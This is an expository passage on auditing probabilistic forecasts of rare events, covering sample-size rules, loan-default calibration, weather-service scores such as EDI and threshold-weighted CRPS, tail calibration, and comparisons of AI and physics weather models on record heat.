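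### Published guidance on sample size

Medical statisticians long relied on a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 cases with the event and 100 without. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, trace it to a calculation of the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given error at the 5% level, such as a difference of 0.1 in the AUROC. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review in which just under half of validation studies had fewer than 100 events. *Predicting pain reduction following laparoscopic surgery for endometriosis*, which had 56 to 88, describes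 its validation as exploratory.

Ten expected events can be enough to detect a doubled risk, but measuring the size of an error takes many more. Even 100 may be too few. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model for blood clots in the deep veins. With 100 events, the 95% interval for the calibration slope had an average width of 0.46, so a typical study could not have distinguished a slope of 0.8 from the correct value of 1. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.2 took 531 events.

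The newer approach is to choose the precision first and work out the sample from it. For the observed-to-expected ratio, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give the formula

*N* = (1 − *φ*) / (*φ* × SE²)

where *N* is the number of cases, *φ* is the event rate and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. The first three rows below are their examples, and the last two apply the formula to the loans:

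| Event rate | 95% interval if the ratio is 1 | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 to 1.10 | 385 | 193 |
| 10% | 0.90 to 1.10 | 3,461 | 346 |
| 10% | 0.71 to 1.41 | 294 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 to 1.10 | 384,000 | 384 |
| 0.1% | 0.71 to 1.41 | 33,000 | 33 |

When the event rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, an audit needs about a hundred times as many cases but almost the same number of events. The number of events needed depends far more on the chosen precision. Riley and colleagues point out that requiring a ratio to be within 10% of its true value can be needlessly strict for uncommon events, where that margin corresponds to a tiny difference in risk. An auditor who has already set a tolerance can choose the precision to match it.

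The method repeats this calculation for the calibration slope, the AUROC and the model's usefulness for decisions, and takes the largest sample. The slope usually requires the most patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated that evaluating a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients required 423 patients for the ratio but 949, including 408 with the event, for the slope. They also simulated 100 studies that were too small, with about 43 events each. A perfectly calibrated model appeared badly miscalibrated in many of these studies. Among patients with a stated risk below 5%, the estimated event rate ranged from about zero to 30%.

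A sample size that gives the target precision on average will often miss it in a single study. In the London example, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that a 90% chance of a precise enough calibration slope required 1,181 patients, compared with 1,056 under the standard method. But they recommended only 522, because the extra precision would have done little to improve treatment decisions. An auditor of rare events could drop the slope for the same reason if users act only on risks in a narrow range.

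Collecting more data doesn't help if some of it is wrong. In *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated correct models with a few mistyped inputs. One bad record in a thousand raised the false-alarm rate of a standard test from 5% to 12%, and ten in a thousand raised it to 63%. Errors in the outcomes are at least as serious when events are rare. If a bank wrongly records one in every thousand repaid loans as a default, the records for the 10,000 borrowers will contain about 10 false defaults, as many as the advisor predicted in total.

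### When there are too few events

Take a lender that makes 2,000 loans a year at a stated risk of 0.1%. It expects 2 defaults a year, and a test on one year's loans would catch a doubled risk only 21% of the time. It has five options, each of which depends on an assumption:

| Option | Effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pool sites | Five such lenders together expect 10 defaults a year | The advisor makes the same error at each lender |
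| Lengthen the window | Five years of loans give 10 expected defaults | The advisor and the borrowers stay much the same |
| Use a milder event | If the stated risk of being 30 days overdue is 0.5%, one year gives 10 expected events | An error in the milder risk implies a similar error in the risk of default |
| Widen the tolerance | One year gives an 81% chance of catching a fourfold error | Users can live with smaller errors |
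| Declare the question untestable | No verdict on calibration | Other evidence is good enough to decide whether to use the advisor |

Bank supervisors have dealt with this problem for two decades. The Basel Committee's *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005) responded to banks that had too few losses to test their models. The committee's *Credit risk* (2026) still recommends pooling data with other banks, provided the data are relevant to the bank's own loans. It also allows a bank to merge similar groups of borrowers, such as those rated AAA, AA and A. Merging gives each test more outcomes but can hide errors that cancel out across groups. Pooling data adds less than it seems to if the banks all face the same recession.

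A longer window covers different economic conditions, but a language model is unlikely to stay the same for five years. Results for one version may not carry over even to a successor built in the same way. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) separates the uncertainty due to a model's limited development data from that due to the test sample. In its case study, the development data accounted for 78% of the uncertainty in the calibration slope. Collecting more test outcomes would reduce only the other 22%.

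Auditing a milder event, such as a missed payment instead of a default, is quick and takes little effort, but it assumes that an advisor who is calibrated on the milder event is also calibrated on the serious one. That assumption is hard to check. People miss payments because they forgot or changed banks, and they default because they lost their job, so an advisor could judge the first risk well and the second badly. The audit also needs the probability the advisor gave for the milder event at the time, so the log has to include it from the start.

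Widening the tolerance requires no new data, but the users have to agree to the larger losses that it allows.

If none of these assumptions is believable, the auditor should say that the question can't be settled from the outcomes. The Basel Committee accepts this for some portfolios and suggests reviewing how the bank developed the model, checking that the bank follows its own procedures, and comparing its estimates with outside benchmarks. Where an estimate is too unreliable to use, a bank can calculate its capital from the upper bound instead. With no defaults in 2,000 loans, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15%, so the lender would plan for a risk 50% higher than the advisor stated.

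## How weather services score forecasts of rare events

Weather services issue forecasts every day and learn the outcomes soon afterwards, so they have had more practice than almost anyone in scoring forecasts of rare events. They have found several times that a score that looks sensible can rank the worse forecaster higher.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

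| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored his tornado forecasts by the percentage that were correct, which was 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

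Gilbert proposed leaving out the 2,680 easy cases and dividing the 28 hits by the 123 occasions with a tornado, a tornado forecast or both, which gives 0.23. He then adjusted for luck. 100 random warnings would produce 1.8 hits on average, and subtracting 1.8 from both 28 and 123 before dividing gives 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the hit rate, the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51), and subtracted the false-alarm rate, the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one (72 of 2,752). That gives 0.52. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado gets zero on all three measures. Forecasters still use them, mostly under later names.

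Unlike these numbers, the table shows that Finley forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred (100 times versus 51). It also lets a reader attach a probability to each type of forecast, since a tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. An auditor can do the same for an advisor that gives only verbal warnings, provided the log includes the cases where it gave none.

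### Why scores collapse as events get rarer

*Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) examines 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As the amount of rain required to count as an event increased, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell toward zero, while the odds ratio, another common measure, rose toward infinity. A good system and a mediocre one can then get nearly the same score.

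The table below shows the pattern for an imaginary forecaster who issues exactly as many warnings as there are events. The hit rate falls by 37% with each tenfold drop in the base rate, which is close to the decline that the Eskdalemuir results imply for heavy rain.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | Gilbert (adjusted for luck) | Peirce | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 92.6% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
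| 1% | 40% | 98.8% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 99.85% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.01% | 16% | 99.98% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

As events become rarer, this forecaster's accuracy approaches 100% and its scores on Gilbert's and Peirce's measures approach zero, even though it always does far better than chance. At a base rate of 0.01%, it catches about one event in six, while random warnings would catch one in 10,000.

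Ferro and Stephenson designed the last column, the extremal dependence index (EDI), to settle at a meaningful value. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, it is

EDI = (ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*)

The logarithms compare how quickly the two rates shrink. Random warnings have equal rates, so they score zero at any base rate, and a forecaster whose hit rate shrinks more slowly than the false-alarm rate stays above zero. A symmetric version, SEDI, gives the same result if the analyst swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

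SEDI = (ln *F* − ln *H* − ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − *H*)) / (ln *F* + ln *H* + ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − *H*))

Both indices replace an older score that had two serious flaws. A forecaster could get a perfect score by warning every time, and the score changed with the base rate even when the hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same. In one of Ferro and Stephenson's examples, the hit rate is 55% and the false-alarm rate is 5% in two periods, but events are three times as common in the later period. The older score falls from 0.59 to 0.34, while EDI stays at 0.67.

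Ferro and Stephenson advise calculating either index only after moving the warning threshold so that the number of warnings equals the number of events. Finley's raw table gives an EDI of 0.72, but he issued about twice as many warnings as there were events. His table can't be adjusted because he said only "yes" or "no", so nobody can tell which 51 warnings he would have kept. The adjustment deliberately removes the forecaster's bias, so the index measures something close to discrimination. An auditor who uses the index to compare how well two advisors pick out rare cases still needs the observed-to-expected ratio to check calibration.

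The index is also imprecise when there are few events. Suppose an advisor issues 10 warnings in 10,000 cases and catches 4 of the 10 events. The older score, which is almost equal to EDI when there are as many warnings as events, is 0.77, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.94.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Gilbert and Peirce counted every forecast, but after a disaster people tend to ask only whether anybody predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this gives forecasters a reason to always predict disaster. Its examples include the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the supreme court acquitted them three years later.

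Suppose a second advisor gives each of the 10,000 borrowers a 90% risk of default. Among the 16 who defaulted, it looks nearly perfect, with a Brier score of 0.01 compared with 0.998 for the original advisor, which stated 0.1%. Across all 10,000 borrowers, its score of 0.81 is much worse than the original advisor's 0.0016.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate that the same thing happens with forecasts of quantities, such as temperatures or losses. They use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. For each possible threshold, it takes the Brier score for the event that the outcome exceeds that threshold, and then adds up the results over all thresholds. In their simulation of 10,000 outcomes, the "perfect" forecaster knows everything that anyone could know about each case, the "average" forecaster states the same overall distribution every time,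 and the "extremist" has the perfect forecaster's information but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Average | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the largest outcomes. This effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made them easy to predict, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extremes too. Rare disasters are usually hard to predict, so an audit of them is especially vulnerable to this problem.

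Sorting cases by outcome causes a milder form of the same error. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that checks its sales forecasts for products that sold nothing that day. Those forecasts must look too high, because nobody can forecast sales below zero. Forecasts for only the best-selling products will usually look too low, even if all the forecasts were calibrated. The solution is to group cases by forecast, as a reliability diagram does.

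### Threshold-weighted scores and their limits

An auditor may still want a score that concentrates on large losses. The last column of the table achieves this by restricting the thresholds instead of the cases. If the auditor cares about outcomes above *r*, the threshold-weighted CRPS for an outcome *y* is

∫ᵣ^∞ (*P*(*Y* > *z*) − **1**{*y* > *z*})² d*z*

where *P*(*Y* > *z*) is the stated probability of exceeding *z*, and **1**{*y* > *z*} is 1 if the outcome did exceed it and 0 otherwise. Every case counts, including quiet ones. If a forecaster gives an 80% probability to exceeding each temperature between 40 and 41 degrees and the day reaches only 30, that one-degree range adds 0.64 to the penalty. The extremist therefore comes last again.

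The auditor has to fix the threshold *r* in advance, since the ranking of forecasters can depend on it and a forecaster could otherwise publish only the thresholds at which it scores well. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) simulates forecasters whose ranking changes as the threshold rises. Weighting a score doesn't add information. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores distinguished a true distribution from a similar one with heavier tails, using samples expected to contain about five observations in the tail. For the most extreme thresholds, the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did, because it also used the rest of the data.

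Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, even with unlimited data, no proper score can reliably identify a forecast with the wrong tail (its behavior at increasingly extreme values). For any proper score, a forecast can have a badly wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

For example, suppose losses usually follow an exponential distribution with an average of $1 million, but one loss in a thousand comes from a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding *x* million dollars is 1/(1 + *x*/2)². An advisor that overlooks the heavy-tailed part puts the risk of a loss above $20 million at about 2 in a billion. The true risk is about 8 in a million, or 4,000 times as high. The expected CRPS penalty for a wrong forecast is the squared difference between the stated and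 true probabilities, added up over all thresholds. Here the penalty adds only about 0.00000006 to the true distribution's expected score of about 0.5. If the heavy-tailed part were ten times rarer, the penalty would be a hundred times smaller, but the advisor would still understate the risk of a loss above $20 million by a factor of about 400.

Threshold weighting has the same limitation, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using several scores together doesn't help. The theorem doesn't rule out testing the probability of exceeding one fixed threshold, which an auditor can do by counting how often outcomes exceed it. At a rate of 8 in a million, though, the auditor would need about 1.2 million cases to expect 10 events.

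A single score also doesn't show whether a forecast overstates or understates the risk. Taillardat and colleagues derive a formula under which a forecaster who halves both the scale and the heaviness of a tail can get the same expected score as one who raises both by a little over 60%. A lender relying on the first forecast would be short of reserves, while one relying on the second would tie up money it doesn't need.

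### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues therefore check large events directly, with separate tests of how often they happen and how severe they are. The auditor first chooses a threshold *t*, such as a loss of $100,000, that is high enough to represent extreme cases but low enough that a reasonable number of outcomes exceed it.

To test frequency, the auditor calculates the occurrence ratio:

occurrence ratio = outcomes above *t* / sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding *t*

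If the observed-to-expected ratio for the event "above *t*" is greater than 1, the advisor understated the risk. The auditor repeats the calculation at higher thresholds to see whether the ratio stays near 1.

The severity check uses only the outcomes above *t*, and asks where each one falls within the range of large outcomes that the advisor thought possible. For an outcome *y*, that position is

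*z* = 1 − *P*(*Y* > *y*) / *P*(*Y* > *t*)

Suppose the advisor gave a 2% chance of a loss above $100,000 and a 0.5% chance of one above $300,000, and the loss was $300,000. Then *z* is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. If the advisor forecasts severity correctly, the values of *z* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a quarter of large losses should have a *z* above 0.75. If most values are close to 1, large losses are larger than the advisor forecast. Exaggerating severity doesn't help a forecaster pass this check, even though it uses only cases where the event happened, because exaggeration produces too many values near 0.

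Allen and colleagues also combine the two checks in a single plot. For each *u* between 0 and 1, they divide the number of large outcomes with *z* at or below *u* by the sum of the stated probabilities. The curve's height at *u* = 1 is the occurrence ratio. If the advisor is calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal.

An advisor can pass either check while badly failing the other. If it gives every large loss a tenth of the correct probability, the ratio of any two of those probabilities is still correct. The values of *z* are then perfectly even, and only the occurrence ratio, which is 10, shows the error.

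In an example of the opposite case, two equally large groups of loans have exponentially distributed losses, averaging $100,000 in one group and $10,000 in the other. An advisor that mixes up the groups predicts the right total number of losses above $100,000, so its occurrence ratio is 1. But almost all of these losses come from the group it rates as safer, and they exceed the threshold by far more than it predicted. About 79% of the *z* values are above 0.9, when only 10% should be.

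Allen and colleagues applied the checks to one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts came from an ensemble of 51 simulations run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They were badly calibrated for heavy rain, and their calibration worsened as the rainfall threshold rose. Allen and colleagues then tried two statistical corrections, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a generalized extreme value distribution, which statisticians use for maxima. The logistic version had an average CRPS about 1% better but seriously understated extreme rain, so choosing by the average score would have meant picking the wrong model for flood warnings.

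The extreme value version was much better calibrated, but it failed the severity check at 5 and 10 millimeters (*p* = 0.01 or less), and the test of its occurrence ratio gave *p* = 0.04 at 15 millimeters. These tests treat the cases as independent, but one storm can bring rain to many stations, so the *p*-values overstate the evidence against the forecasts.

Improving a model's forecasts of extreme events can make its ordinary forecasts worse. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained wind-speed models of increasing flexibility for Britain, and none was calibrated for extreme winds. Penalizing errors on extreme winds during training improved those forecasts but harmed overall calibration. If a vendor reports that it has corrected an advisor's forecasts of extreme events, the auditor should also ask for the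 results on ordinary cases.

### Isotonic curves and the parts of a score

For a yes-or-no event, such as a default or a broken temperature record, the auditor can fit the never-decreasing reliability curve that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan use. The method is called isotonic regression. The auditor sorts the cases by stated probability and writes down each outcome as 0 or 1. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, the auditor replaces both with their average, and continues merging neighbors until the sequence never decreases. Here is the result for eight loans:

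| Stated probability | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted frequency | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The curve follows chance patterns as well as real ones. Every loan with a lower stated risk than any loan that defaulted gets a fitted default frequency of zero, but those loans aren't necessarily safe.

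Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan add consistency bands to show how far chance alone could move the curve. The auditor assumes that the stated probabilities are correct, simulates a set of outcomes from them, fits a curve, and repeats this many times. At each stated probability, the 95% band contains 95% of the simulated curves. If the real curve leaves the band, this is evidence of miscalibration. The band is wide when events are rare. If an advisor states a 0.05% risk for 5,000 loans and 0.15% for another 5,000, the band at 0.15% runs from roughly 0.06% to 0.26%, so it would include a true risk more than 50% higher than stated. The band is too narrow when borrowers share an employer or a recession, because the simulation treats their outcomes as independent.

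The fitted frequencies also split the score into parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. Discrimination is how much better the fitted frequencies score than that constant forecast, and miscalibration is how much worse the stated probabilities score than the fitted frequencies. For the eight loans, the stated probabilities have a Brier score of 0.203, the base rate scores 0.234 and the fitted frequencies score 0.146. Miscalibration is therefore 0.057 and discrimination is 0.089. Perfect recalibration would improve the advisor's score from 0.203 to 0.146.

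With so few cases, those parts are mostly noise. The fitted curve cannot score worse than the stated probabilities on the data used to fit it, so even a perfectly calibrated advisor will almost always show some miscalibration. The simulations behind the consistency band also show how much miscalibration to expect by chance. The auditor should compare the advisor's figure with that amount instead of zero.

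### AI weather models and the record heat of 2022

Two studies from October 2026 show how much these choices matter. They respond to work from earlier that year in which Zhang and colleagues concluded that physics-based models forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than AI models.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. Each model gave a single value for each place and time, without a probability. The test covered 708 forecast start times in 2022, and a record meant a value beyond anything seen at that place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The results for heat over land were:

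| Model | Records it missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

The AI models forecast too few records because their developers trained them to minimize squared error, which teaches a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 41 degrees and an 80% chance of 36, the average is 37. If the record is 40 degrees, the model won't forecast a new one, even if its estimate of the risk is correct. HRES instead simulates one possible future, which sometimes breaks the record.

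When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on the records that happened, HRES generally came first, as Zhang and colleagues had found. That measure ignores false alarms, so it creates the forecaster's dilemma. Under a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts them, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's penalty for heat. However, this score penalizes a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. A forecast one degree below the record when the temperature ends up one degree above it adds 1 point to the penalty, while the reverse error adds 3. The score would be a poor choice for a city where a missed heatwave does far more harm than a false alarm.

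Splitting the scores into parts explains most of the reversal. The models differed mainly in miscalibration. Their discrimination was similar, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. An auditor who saw only one of the rankings might replace an advisor that should have been recalibrated instead. The auditor should publish the misses and false alarms alongside any score, and choose the score according to how much each kind of error harms the users.

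Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, avoided the problem of single-valued forecasts by comparing ensembles, which give probabilities. They tested two AI systems, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also tested a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The first three columns of figures below are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from 12 hours to five days:

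| Ensemble | Occurrence ratio, hottest 10% | Occurrence ratio, records | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | about 1 | 0.97 | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics, raw | 1.14 | 1.48 | baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 0.89 | 0.72 | 14% | 9–16% |

The raw physics ensemble underestimated how often records would occur, with 148 happening for every 100 it implied. After the correction, the forecasts overestimated them, with 72 happening for every 100 implied. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution used in the correction has too heavy a tail for record temperatures. Yet the correction improved the Brier score, so an auditor who checked only that score would have missed the new error. Auditors should check the tail again after any recalibration,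 especially one fitted mainly to ordinary cases.

The AI ensembles also passed the severity check. The distribution of their *z* values never differed from an even spread by more than 2 percentage points. The last column of the table is weaker evidence because it covers only records that happened, which favors forecasters who exaggerate. The corrected physics ensemble does as well in that column as the AI systems, even though it overstates the risk.

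HRES predicted too many heat records in one study, while the raw physics ensemble from the same center gave them too little probability in the other. These results are compatible, because HRES is a single high-resolution run, and Wessel and colleagues defined records by hour of the day as well as by month. But an auditor can't assume that a calibration result for one product applies to another, even when both come from the same organization.

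Biegert and colleagues also confirm a narrower version of Zhang and colleagues' finding, in which AI models forecast too few records when they give only an average. This doesn't mean that AI models contain less information about extremes, or that AI ensembles understate them. Similarly, an AI advisor that gives only the most likely outcome will almost never predict a rare default, however well it estimates the risk.

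Wessel and colleagues used only one year of data and one variable. A single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighboring grid cells, so their hundreds of thousands of record-breaking cases represent far fewer independent events. It remains open whether the AI models' advantage extends to rarer events such as tropical cyclones.

The results also depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast, which contained 795,818 record cases for 2022. ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that many studies use, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score than both AI systems for records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems again did better, with WeatherNext2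 ahead of the physics ensemble by 10% at three days. A bank with two definitions of default could face the same problem if its log has no settlement rule.

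## How seasonal and climate forecasters cope with long lead times and few cases

Forecasters who predict summer weather get one outcome a year for each place. Thirty years of forecasts for one place will include about ten summers among the hottest third, but most likely no 1-in-100 summer. To get more evidence, forecasters test their models on past years, pool results from many places and study milder, more common events. An auditor of three-year default forecasts can borrow these methods, although tests on past years are less trustworthy for AI.

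### Hindcasts

A hindcast is a forecast of a past period made with a present model, as if the outcome were unknown. ECMWF produced thirty years of them for System 4, a physics-based seasonal model that it introduced in 2011. For summer temperatures in one place, the procedure in Weisheimer and Palmer's *On the Reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (2013) goes like this:

1. Freeze the current version of the model.
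2. Start it on May 1, 1981, using only observations from before that date.
3. Run it 51 times from slightly different starting points, to the end of August.
4. Subtract the model's average summer temperature from each run, and the observed average from the observed temperature.
5. Count the runs that fall in the hottest third of summers. If 34 of the 51 do, the stated probability is 67%.
6. Record whether the real summer was in the hottest third.
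7. Repeat for every year to 2010.

The fourth step corrects a model that always runs too warm or too cold. The averages have to leave out the year being forecast, because a real forecaster wouldn't have known that year's outcome. This form of cross-validation matters most when there are few years. In a five-year test, a summer 1 degree warmer than the other four would look only 0.8 degrees warmer if the average included it. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) had only five years for testing an ECMWF AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, so they compared each year with the other four.

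Cross-validation doesn't correct for trying many models and reporting the best. If a team tests 20 unrelated models with no skill on 30 years of data, the best one's correlation with the outcomes will average about 0.35 by luck alone. In *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) warn that forecasters have inflated their results this way and ask them to disclose how many models they considered.

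The forecaster then compares the hindcasts with the base rate. A constant forecast of one third has a Brier score of 0.222, so a useful model has to score lower. But the base rate can be out of date. If the climate has warmed so much that half of recent summers fall in the old hottest third, a model with a forecast of 50% every year will have a Brier score 10% lower than the old base rate's, even though its forecasts don't distinguish one summer from another. Aitken and colleagues suggest adjusting the base rate for such trends. A lender should do the same if defaults have been rising for years.

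The number of runs also affects the score. Even if the runs represent the true probability *p* perfectly, the share of *M* runs with the event varies by chance, which adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*M* to the expected Brier score. When *p* is one third, this penalty is 0.022 for ten runs and 0.004 for 51. Hindcasts often have fewer runs than live forecasts because there are so many of them to make. Schloer and colleagues used 10 runs for hindcasts and 200 for live forecasts. A "fair" score removes the expected penalty. For the Brier score, if *i* of the *M* runs contain the event, the forecaster subtracts

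*i*(*M* − *i*) / (*M*²(*M* − 1))

The corrected score estimates how the model would score with unlimited runs, which helps in comparing models. But if users acted on probabilities from ten runs, an audit of that advice should also report the uncorrected score.

### Five grades of reliability

Weisheimer and Palmer wanted to rate how good seasonal forecasts were on a scale of 1 to 5, in response to a question in a British government report. They used System 4's hindcasts of temperature and rainfall for 21 land regions, in summer and winter, from 1981 to 2010. The events were seasons in the lower third (cold or dry) and the upper third (warm or wet), which gave 168 combinations of region, season and event.

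For each combination, they drew a reliability diagram and fitted a straight line through it, giving more weight to points that represented more forecasts. The slope of this line is in ordinary probabilities, unlike the calibration slope, which uses log-odds. It should be 1. A slope of zero means that the event was no more common when the model gave it a high probability. To measure the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap, which means drawing hindcasts at random with replacement and fitting the line again. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 75% of the slopes as the interval. The grade depends on where that interval lies:

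| Grade | Interval for the slope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, perfect | Includes 1 and stays above 0.5 | Warm winters in the Sahel |
| 4, still very useful | Stays above 0.5 but excludes 1 | Wet summers in East Africa |
| 3, marginally useful | Stays above 0 but reaches below 0.5 | Dry winters in West Africa |
| 2, not useful | Includes 0 | Dry summers in Southern Europe |
| 1, dangerously useless | Below 0 | Dry summers in Northern Europe |

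The limit of 0.5 comes from the Brier score, on which a forecast beats the base rate only if the true frequency is closer to the forecast than to the base rate. If the forecast is 60% and the base rate is 33%, the event has to happen more than about 47% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two.

Temperature forecasts did well. Their most common grade was 4, only forecasts of cold winters in Northern Asia got a 2, and none got a 1. Rainfall forecasts most often got a 3. In Northern Europe, dry summers were less common when the model gave them a higher probability, so ignoring the forecast would have been better than using it.

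An auditor could grade an AI advisor in the same way, but the scheme has weaknesses. Because a 75% interval is narrow, a forecast whose true slope is zero still has about a one-in-eight chance of getting the worst grade, and with 168 combinations some grades are probably wrong. The scheme also can't show whether the stated probabilities are too high or too low on average, because the average probability is one third by definition. The auditor still needs the observed-to-expected ratio for that.

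The grades also depend on the number of runs. Suppose a model's runs represent the true probabilities perfectly, and those probabilities vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around one third. The slope would be 1 with unlimited runs, but about 0.71 with 51 runs and about 0.32 with ten, because chance differences between runs make the stated probabilities too extreme. A perfect model could therefore get a grade of 3 only because it was run too few times.

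Weisheimer and Palmer caution that thirty years is a small sample for recalibrating forecasts to correct a poor slope. A correction that fits those years may not work on new ones.

### Pooling places and using milder events

Thirty years in one region contain about ten seasons in the upper third. Pooling all 21 regions gives 630 region-years and about 210 such seasons. The region-years aren't independent, because one El Niño (a warming of the tropical Pacific) can affect the weather on several continents. If the correlation between any two regions in the same year were 0.1, the design effect would be 3, and the 630 region-years would be worth about 210 independent ones. System 4's grades also show that its errors differ between regions, so the pooled result describes an average region and may be wrong for Northern Europe.

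Using the upper third instead of a rare extreme provides far more events, but as with missed payments and defaults, good calibration on the milder event may not carry over. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution, and a forecaster gets the average right but makes the spread 20% too narrow:

| Event | True probability | Stated probability | Observed-to-expected ratio | Events in 630 region-years |
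|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper third | 33% | 29.5% | 1.13 | 210 |
| Upper tenth | 10% | 5.5% | 1.8 | 63 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.18% | 5.5 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0056% | 18 | 0.6 |

The forecaster expected 186 events in the upper third, and 210 happened. After allowing for a design effect of 3, that difference could easily be chance, so the forecaster would pass while understating the 1-in-100 risk by a factor of more than five. The upper tenth is a much better test despite having fewer events, because 63 happened and the forecaster expected only 34, which is hard to explain by chance even with the same design effect. The auditor should test the rarest event that the data can support and check whether the ratio of observed to expected events grows as the events get rarer, as in tests of tail calibration. A lender could compare this ratio for losses above $10,000, $30,000 and $100,000.

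### Judging projections over several decades

A climate projection for the next thirty years depends on how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which climate scientists don't claim to know. If emissions turn out lower than assumed, the projection will show too much warming even if the climate model is right.

Scientists separate the two errors by comparing the warming with the change in radiative forcing, which measures how much greenhouse gases and other influences alter the Earth's energy balance. Suppose a model projects 0.9 degrees of warming based on an assumed forcing increase of 1.5 watts per square meter, but forcing rises by only 1 watt per square meter and the world warms by 0.6 degrees. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the model's response of 0.6 degrees per watt per square meter was correct.

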